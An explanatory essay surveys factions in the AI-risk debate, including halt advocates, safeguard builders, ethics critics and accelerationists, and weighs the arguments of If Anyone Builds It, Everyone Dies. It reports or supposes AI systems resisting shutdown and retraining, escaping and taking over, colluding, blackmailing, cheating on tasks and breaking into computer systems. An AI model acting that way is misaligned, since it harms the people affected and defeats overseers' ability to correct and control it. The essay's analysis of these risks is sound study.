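# Alarm, mitigation and the existential-risk framing: how people who work on AI risk disagree

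## What the disagreement is about and who takes part

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), or work to reduce them, disagree about two separate questions. The first is whether human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, is the right way to frame the danger. The second, among people who accept that framing, is whether to warn the public and press for a halt or to build safeguards while development continues. Public debate often treats them as one question. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the campaigning group Future of Life Institute, complains in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that most people, including top decision-makers, see everyone as either for AI or against it. He says people often ask him, "Are you a boomer or a doomer?"

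### The terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By this definition, a future in which people survive but machines rule them permanently counts as an existential catastrophe. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting media depictions of AI, reserves it for events that would cause human extinction.

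Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of extinction. There is no agreed number of deaths at which it begins, so researchers have to set a threshold for each study. Morris's examples are mostly of people misusing a powerful system, for instance to design weapons or commit serious cybercrimes. The extinction scenarios usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Most people who fear superintelligence expect it to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly whatever humans can.

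Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, whereas people's preferences conflict and someone has to decide whose count. They also consider "misalignment" a euphemism when a biased program causes someone to lose a job.

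P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people's figures are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome and time horizon, and often they don't. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, has given 10%, 20% and 50% on different occasions. Some of that variation depends on whether Hinton takes other people's views into account. In 2024 Hinton's estimate was above 50% without them and 10 to 20% with them.

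### Why one answer does not settle the other

The table gives a real example for each combination of answers. The bottom row uses a broader version of the question of what to do, so that it includes people who care about AI's harms but don't start from extinction.

| | Press to stop or restrict development | Build protections while development continues |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is the right frame | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic |
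| Other harms matter more | Populist campaigners against data centres | Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers |

Yudkowsky and Amodei both take the risk of extinction seriously. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down", while Amodei signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and went on building frontier models. Justen reports both in *A guide to the AI tribes*. He also credits Gebru and Mitchell, whose camp thinks talk of extinction crowds out present harm, with joint work on a safeguard called model cards, the now common documents that set out what a model is for and how well it performs. The writer Jasmine Sun calls the campaigners against data centres "AI populists". In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, she said they see AI as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power.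 Their demands can be as drastic as those of people who fear extinction, and they may well dislike the technology more. Justen remarks that the typical safety advocate enjoys a ride in a driverless taxi and is still generally pro-technology.

Some people don't fit neatly into any category. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim that AGI is close and blames the people who made that claim for helping AI companies become too powerful. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also wants society to work much harder on safety, because even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time.

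Four positions recur in these arguments. Halt advocates think the danger is so great that development of superintelligence should stop, and say so publicly. Safeguard builders accept that the danger is serious and work on technical or institutional protections while development continues. Present-harms critics think the extinction framing diverts attention from harm that AI already does. Extinction sceptics think the arguments for AI-caused extinction are weak or untestable. A person can hold more than one of these views, and many present-harms critics are also extinction sceptics.

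Tegmark draws a different line between the people who accept the danger. One camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because they think someone will build it anyway and it had better be their own company or country. The other camp wants no race. He offered the chief executives of the leading American AI companies the chance to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did, although several had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Commenters on Tegmark's original post objected to sorting people into sides instead of naming the belief in dispute, and a reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called the framing counterproductive. The division also leaves out anyone who works on safeguards without believing that any company or country ought to win a race.

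### Where the communities came from

The early writers on superintelligence began as enthusiasts. Around 1995, the teenage Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, were on a mailing list called the Extropians, for people who wanted technology to remove the limits on human life. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that the purpose of life was to reach the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own) "as fast as possible". Justen, whose account of this history is second-hand but detailed, dates the change of mind to around 2001, when Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI and never found a satisfying answer. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute later became MIRI. A blog grew into LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning where people took AGI seriously long before most academics did. Bostrom founded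 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book made the "paperclip maximizer" famous, an imagined AI that destroys humanity to use the planet's resources for making paperclips.

These people also helped start the AI race they came to fear. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind founders Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. In 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, partly so that Hassabis would not control AGI alone.

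The money came from effective altruism, a movement with roots among Oxford philosophers that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. It first focused on extreme poverty. As its leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, preventing extinction became a higher priority, since extinction would prevent every future life. The movement's largest funder in this field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but by 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk an official focus. It has since given more than $530 million to the cause, according to Justen, who discloses working for a journalism centre that the funder supports.

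People disagree about where effective altruists now stand on a halt. The person who reposted Tegmark's essay on the effective altruism forum lamented that most of the movement's money and influence backs the race. Another user replied with an informal poll of 39 forum users, in which 60% favoured either some kind of pause or never building AGI. Nobody from the large funders took part, so both claims could be true.

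The safety teams inside AI companies recruited heavily from these circles. In 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust its leadership to take safety seriously enough. In 2024 the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superintelligence, also left in public disagreement. Advocates of a halt who are close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical, while people closer to Open Philanthropy are more likely to see it as a cautious company that can do research and set standards at the frontier that outsiders could not.

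Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, whereas alignment research has roots in control theory, the study of how to keep a system on its intended course. AI ethics took shape as a field in the mid-2010s, spurred on by 2016 findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in prison sentencing tools. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and researchers began to meet at a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their concerns include the low pay of workers who label data for AI companies. In 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute over the risks of ever-larger language models. Many in the field concluded that companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

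Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was the last of these positions to appear, on Twitter in late 2022. Its anonymous founder argued from physics that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, so people should help the process along. Investors such as Marc Andreessen spread a milder version. Supporters fear that governments will use AI rules to extend their own power and that large companies will use them to shut out small ones. They also argue that delay would mean losing cures and discoveries. UnHerd (2025) adds a historical grievance, that environmental regulation held back nuclear power in the late twentieth century after activists made similarly "existential" arguments. Most accelerationists dismiss catastrophic risk as fantasy. The founder, however, holds that consciousness must move out of biological bodies to spread to the stars, an outcome that a halt advocate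 could consider catastrophic.

### "Doomer" and "alarmist"

Opponents supplied both labels. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", naming Musk and Stephen Hawking among them. ITIF (2016) reported that the alarmists had won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. Musk, the most prominent "alarmist" of the day, was therefore also funding safeguards. ITIF objected that his warnings would scare off funding and slow progress.

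Before the dispute over AI, "doomer" referred in the 2000s to people on internet forums who expected society to collapse when the oil ran out. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name, one of several mocking ones modelled on "boomer", to a cartoon of a despairing young man who had stopped trying. Writers on climate change took it up soon afterwards. The "doom" in p(doom) began separately, as a dark in-joke among people who worried about AI. Its first known use is probably in a 2009 comment on LessWrong.

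Critics of several kinds have used the word "doomer". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* extends the label to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and treats his warnings as "panic marketing". Ethics researchers have seldom used the word, preferring "fearmongering" and "alarmism". But sympathetic accounts describe ethics researchers as raising the alarm too, about discrimination.

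People called "doomers" mostly prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety, as the journalist Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. They object that "doomer" is vague. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer, separates the view that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice, which many heads of AI companies hold, from the view that it is highly probable. They also object that the word confuses how likely a person thinks extinction is with what that person wants done about it, as the wider debate often does, and that it turns a belief that new evidence might change into an identity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern about AI "isn't about imminence", so a disappointing model does not refute it.

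People who use the word have a fair reply: the obvious alternative, "AI safety", no longer identifies a specific group. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* holds that the group first called itself "AI safety", until people with smaller concerns than extinction took over the name. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* likened the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone favoured but whose meaning depended on the speaker. Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool poses no safety problem for the people it harms.

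### How the map of the factions changed

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders divided the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers feared extinction, the reformers fought present injustice, and the warriors spoke of national security and competition with China. This account is not neutral, since Schneier and Sanders say that they agree with the reformers' concerns. It also groups together everyone who fears extinction. Schneier and Sanders noticed that many "doomsayers" were building AI at full speed and took this as a sign that a pause was unrealistic, but it could equally have been a sign that the doomsayers were two factions. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) had already listed those who wanted caution separately from those who wanted to stop indefinitely.

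Justen drew a later map some time after December 2025. It shows the people who fear extinction as divided, most sharply over Anthropic. The ethics researchers have merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that also objects to its use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Accelerationists, whom the 2023 map did not show as a faction, are now part of a "Tech Right" with influence in the White House. A populist right that distrusts the technology companies opposes them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes this group as worried about jobs, children, local communities and the power of a tiny elite. Justen no longer lists the warriors as a tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington now invokes beating China, often in support of opposite policies.

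By the summer of 2026, the same people were making arguments from opposing camps. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how the US government, in an executive order of June 2, praised light regulation but also asked companies for access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction at the end of the month. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond human control and asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of pacing it. The Internet Governance Project, which would rather leave AI to market constraints, finds it incoherent to seek that kind of cooperation while trying to deny China advanced chips. The letter also makes it harder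 to separate sounding the alarm from building safeguards, because its signatories publicly warned about a technology their own employers were developing.

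## The case for sounding the alarm and stopping development

The best-known statement of the case for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die, and they mean this literally. But they make no firm forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and they weren't worried about the systems that existed when they wrote.

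The book became a bestseller. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who had praised it. Specialists were more divided. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book's first two parts are the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. But they did not persuade him of its thesis, and he would probably tell people to skip the last part, which discusses what to do about the risk.

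The argument for stopping development has four premises: engineers create AI systems by training them rather than designing them, training does not reliably determine a system's goals, a far more capable system with different goals would defeat humanity, and nobody could undo the first failure.

### Growing a system instead of designing it

Engineers make a large language model by arranging billions of numbers, called weights, into a mathematical structure and running an algorithm that adjusts them as it processes trillions of words. Kraus (2025) remarks in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

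This premise is empirical, and reviewers mostly accept it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter version of the same case, quotes a researcher at OpenAI who wrote in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Better tools for inspecting AI systems could eventually make the premise false. The book's thesis allows for that, since it covers only methods and knowledge close to today's.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier accepts the fact but doubts that it supports the conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand, and he already expected it to have alien values. Collier also thinks the training process could count in our favour, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and habits of thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds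 It, Everyone Dies* that today's systems do differ from the ones Yudkowsky first imagined, but not in ways that change the outcome. If he is right, the opacity of modern AI makes the problem harder to fix but does not cause it.

### What training leaves a system wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything. Stockfish, a chess program, defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, so they describe it as wanting to win. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want. According to MIRI, a system can complete a long task in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to its objective despite obstacles.

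Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this step. People who are less afraid usually imagine a much better ChatGPT, which answers questions brilliantly and has no long-term goals of its own, rather than a superintelligent agent that its builders would have to outwit. Piper complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue against the possibility of such a chatbot, though she adds that AI companies are openly trying to build more than that.

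Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could choose what an AI system wants, and they draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat because that taste led them to good food. Now that junk food exists, the same taste makes people crave ice cream. Training might likewise give an AI motives that produce helpful behaviour in training but something quite different in situations that never came up there. MIRI distinguishes picking the right goal for a system, called outer alignment, from getting any chosen goal into it at all, called inner alignment. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, and thinks we are a long way from having to worry about badly specified goals.

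This premise is largely theoretical, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack it hardest. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Their main objection is that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the algorithm that trains an AI, adjusts every weight directly. They think the way a human brain learns is a closer parallel. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably grow up to agree.

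MIRI's published answer is that deep learning, though much less random than natural selection, also finds simple solutions first and builds on them. That may be true, but it doesn't address the point about the genome. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of current AI systems. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that this misbehaviour is recognisably human, and that most chatbots behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the good behaviour weak evidence, because companies repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues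 find that reply unfair, because the same reasoning would imply that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office. They conclude that no observation could count against the theory.

The complaint has some force, since Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count its good behaviour as evidence against it. But an AI company has a reason to train a model to seem friendly, and the colleague with the cookies has had no such training. After finishing the book, Piper was as uncertain as before about whether developers could shape what an AI wants well enough to keep people alive.

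### Instrumental convergence

An AI system might have aims its developers did not intend without causing a catastrophe. The argument that such a system would kill everyone depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that most aims give a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources.

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If someone switches the AI off, the ball stops, so the AI has reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. It has reason to resist being given a new goal, because that would also stop the ball. It also has reason to seek more energy, equipment and control over its surroundings, since these make success more likely. None of this reasoning depends on the ball, so it should hold for almost any long-term goal.

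People would then be an obstacle, because they might switch the system off or build a rival to it, and they use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses. MIRI also describes a case in which people pose no threat to the system, but it builds machinery so fast that the waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable. Marcus objected in a review of the book that existing AIs have shown no ill will towards people, and Mowshowitz replied that the danger lies in indifference, much as builders are indifferent to the weeds on a construction site.

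A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's round-up objected that a superintelligence would be insane to kill the people it depends on. It would run on some of the most complex machines ever built, and replacing them as they wear out takes a global supply chain and the knowledge of millions of people. The reader still saw a major risk that humans would lose control. MIRI expects a superintelligence to automate such work and find people no more useful than horses were after the car. Who is right depends on how completely machines could run an industrial economy, which nobody has shown.

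Instrumental convergence is a theoretical claim about which actions would serve a goal. How strongly trained systems act on such reasons is an empirical question, and more evidence on it was available by 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. They say the agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is roughly what the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because a system can acquire resources for a task without any lasting aim to control the world. Even Barnett and colleagues had named cheating on tasks as one of the more plausible risks.

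### Whether people would lose

MIRI asks readers to picture advanced AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting such an AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Piper prefers to compare them to a five-year-old trying to trick a parent, who fails because the child doesn't know what gives a trick away.

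Part of this premise is empirical, since transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and game-playing programs have gone well beyond the best human players. The theoretical part is that faster and better thinking would give an AI power over the physical world. MIRI admits that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but it expects a superintelligence to get around this by planning carefully and working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments faster.

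Kraus is not convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's three-chapter story about a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could make each of these steps harder, for example by tightening security at AI companies and laboratories. Cheap AI models could also read everything a more capable one writes and look for signs of a plot. And by the time a superintelligence exists, there might be billions of other capable AI agents to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side either, and that they might collude. This reply assumes that training fails to determine which goals an AI ends up with, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

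Marcus objects that the story requires a series of unlikely events, which makes it very unlikely as a whole. Mowshowitz replies that Sable tries many plans at once and keeps others in reserve, so the failure of one wouldn't save anyone. That answers the statistical objection well, but each failed attempt might expose the AI. Kraus also finds it implausible that people living with AI as capable as Sable would have no meaningful regulation and never suspect a machine.

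### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction and the time when it could do both. They write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", but that these have to work after it, on the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, whose faults often appear only when it is too far away to repair.

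Everyone agrees that extinction is irreversible, but people disagree about how much they can learn from smaller failures beforehand. Collier thinks the premise depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book hardly tries to justify. If AI improves steadily, people can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Collier observes that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none. Barnett and colleagues make the same point by comparing AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where developers can still find and correct problems.

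Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't require a jump, and that Sable cannot improve itself much until well after people have lost power. He compares the situation to astronomers spotting an asteroid late. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which would help, but they would have only one chance to deflect it. On this view, current safety research is useful but nowhere near enough.

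Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't provide a second chance at the final test, but it could make that test more like the earlier ones. Harms says it is hard to call whether the first dangerous system will closely resemble current models. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it is difficult to reconcile with near-certainty that everyone will die.

A related dispute is whether AI could help solve the problem. Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI systems might soon be able enough to produce useful ideas about alignment while still being safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI able to find the solution unaided would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Mowshowitz, who otherwise defends the book, disagrees with them here. He calls the time people are getting with AIs between these two levels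 of ability "a major source of hope", even if it lasts only a few years.

### The argument for speaking bluntly

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, but their case for a halt doesn't depend on a figure that high. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would far more than justify shutting down the whole field. Someone who doubts every premise a little could still end up above 5%. Whether they should then support a halt depends on what people would lose from a halt and how much risk other plans would leave.

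Halt advocates also argue that experts who believe a technology may kill everyone owe it to the people who would die, and who have had no say, to state that belief without softening it. Politicians can't respond sensibly to a danger that their advisers have played down. Yudkowsky is scathing about campaigners who warn that AI might end life on Earth and then, as Piper puts it, ask companies to accept voluntary audits. People who hear such a small request may well conclude that the danger is small too. If a plane has an even chance of crashing, it makes sense to ground it before running tests.

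Frank warnings are also part of the plan. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the supplement's page on a halt, predicts that governments will be tempted to run secret projects if they see superintelligence as a strategic asset, but much less so if their leaders understand that they and their families would die. A leader who has heard only a cautious version of the warning has little reason to give up the asset.

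Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but he defends them for saying what they believe and asking for what they think is necessary. He says people who think smaller measures would help should ask for those. Less frightened experts therefore have the same duty to be candid, and one who privately puts the risk at 10% but repeats "everyone dies" to get attention would also be misinforming policymakers. Yudkowsky also believes blunt demands are more popular, because Americans already dislike AI. Piper has no idea whether he is right, and people who build safeguards often think the opposite.

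### What a halt would involve

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because survival was unattainable. MIRI now presents a halt as the way to survive and has moved much of its effort into promoting one, though anyone who remembers that post might take the campaign as an expression of despair. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "defeatist" to give a single p(doom), because the figure doesn't show whether the speaker thinks people can't prevent the catastrophe or thinks they can but won't. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, their colleague Aaron Scher presented a treaty as a way to gain time to develop AI safely. Halt advocates are therefore proposing a solution, and it is misleading to contrast people who raise the alarm with people who offer solutions. Their critics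 doubt that governments would adopt a halt, or that it is the best solution.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban because it thinks a superintelligence built by a careful democracy would be as deadly as any other. It first asks for an "off switch", meaning the inspectors, records and agreed procedures that governments would need to stop frontier AI projects quickly. MIRI hopes the off switch will attract people who reject a full ban, because it would also be useful in smaller emergencies.

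The supplement describes three things to control, the simplest of which is the production of AI chips. Only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the chips, and these firms depend on a 200-ton machine that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy that supply chain.

Governments would also have to monitor the chips that already exist. When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips running for months, in buildings that satellites can see and that use as much power as a small city. Hiding one inside a mountain would not be easy, because by their estimate a secret site with 200,000 chips and its own diesel generators would need about twenty tanker trucks of fuel every day. *Article V* of the draft treaty would gather chips in declared sites, where inspectors could check how operators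 use them or confirm that they are off. This would also make the chips easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty.

Research is the hardest to control, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish or carry out certain kinds of AI research. They expect some people to continue anyway, but more slowly. Notes to *Article IX* suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Every advance before a ban makes the ban harder to enforce, so Yudkowsky and Soares want even governments that aren't yet convinced of the danger to start tracking chips.

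Collier reports that the book proposes banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She says mainstream safety organisations consider such policies impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy. Harms points out that eight of those chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would affect few private owners. People could keep the AI tools they already have, and he favours exceptions for supervised medical AI. But he accepts that the world would forgo any wealth the next generation of AI would have created if it didn't kill everyone.

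The people proposing the treaty acknowledge its gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in international law, and in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* they describe many of their thresholds as guesses. Scher concedes that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### How MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI differ

The main organisations calling for a halt agree on the danger but would not all stop the same things. MIRI proposes the broadest ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop nearly all AI research and development, probably for decades, because nobody knows how capable an AI can become before it is too late.

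ControlAI, a campaign group, argues on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent the risk, and it asks visitors to take action. Andrea Miotti, who writes for the group's newsletter, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot in his *Time* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The newsletter ties the warning to the week's news. In August 2026, Bilge and Miotti's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* discussed a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous.

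A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain than a ban on most AI research, but someone has to decide which projects count as steps towards it. Miotti had proposed a more measurable rule in 2023, when he drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would limit the computing power that developers could use to build an AI system. An inspector can check whether a developer has exceeded the limit, though better algorithms would keep making the limit out of date.

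PauseAI is a volunteer movement best known for its street protests. It asks for a pause, after which development could resume once developers can show that their systems are safe. MIRI's ban would also end in principle, when scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without disaster, so the two differ mainly in emphasis and in how long they expect to wait. PauseAI's page about extinction relies heavily on warnings from eminent scientists. One of these scientists suggests starting with a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4 that can act on their own, which is much narrower than MIRI's proposal.

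MIRI, once known mainly for its research, now speaks to the general public as well. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Its chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who welcomed the campaign doubted that it would persuade newcomers. The advertisement calls superintelligence a threat to everything people love, but doesn't define the word or explain why the technology would kill anyone.

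## The case for building safeguards while development continues

Some of the people who build safeguards would prefer to halt development. In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, Holden Karnofsky wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. He was less sure that a partial pause would help, so he defended a compromise in which companies keep developing AI but agree in advance which signs of danger would make them stop. Paul Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI, had taken a similar position a few days earlier. He thought a worldwide, well-enforced pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk significantly, but that governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought a pause in the West alone might backfire, because chips would keep accumulating and development would move to countries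 with laxer rules.

Neither man worked for an AI company at the time, though Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company.

Safeguard builders disagree widely about the size of the risk. Christiano puts the chance of irreversible damage to humanity's future at 50%. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things besides extinction. The same year he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that people would have no way to control the technology. Karnofsky has called the risk serious but not inevitable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. These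 people could all work on the same project, since either a 5% or a 50% risk is enough to justify it.

### If one company stops, others continue

Amodei gives the fullest version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because the method for building it is simple and many people know it. If one company stopped, others would develop it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He would instead deny those countries advanced chips, which might give the democracies a lead, and then use some of that lead to build more carefully.

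This is a forecast about politics, and Amodei runs a company that depends on it. It also conflicts with his support for export controls. Those controls can work only because very few firms make advanced chips, and MIRI's proposed treaty relies on the same fact. If governments can use the supply chain to hold China back, they could in principle use it to restrain everyone. Amodei's real disagreement with MIRI is therefore about a question chip technology won't settle, which is whether rival governments would agree to a halt and keep to it.

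The forecast also doesn't show that a worried person should join the race, because one more strong competitor might make everyone go faster. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in *Core Views on AI Safety*, the 2023 statement of its founding argument, and said it had to avoid a situation in which safety research sped up the spread of dangerous technology. Its case for taking part therefore depends on what it can do at the frontier that it couldn't do elsewhere.

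### What access to the strongest models makes possible

*Core Views* argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who work only with small, harmless models could end up studying the wrong thing.

Anthropic's experience since then supports this. Until 2025, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations. That was enough while people mostly used Claude to chat, but Anthropic found by testing its newest models that it was no longer enough once Claude began to use software tools on its own. Developers also hold records that nobody else has. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity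 incidents* (2026).

But a researcher can have access to a frontier model without working for the company that builds it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release, though it relies on companies for access and can't easily retrain the models. The need for access is therefore a strong argument for doing safety research on frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company to build them.

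People who build safeguards also expect a careful company to influence its competitors. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter protections for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. Anthropic also releases its strongest model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. A campaigner outside the industry could recommend this arrangement, but only a developer can show competitors that customers will buy a model released this way.

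The last benefit Anthropic claimed was better evidence for raising an alarm. *Core Views* said that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the company's role would be to demonstrate this and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. An Anthropic researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail was meant to give policymakers something vivid to think about.

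### Learning before the dangerous test

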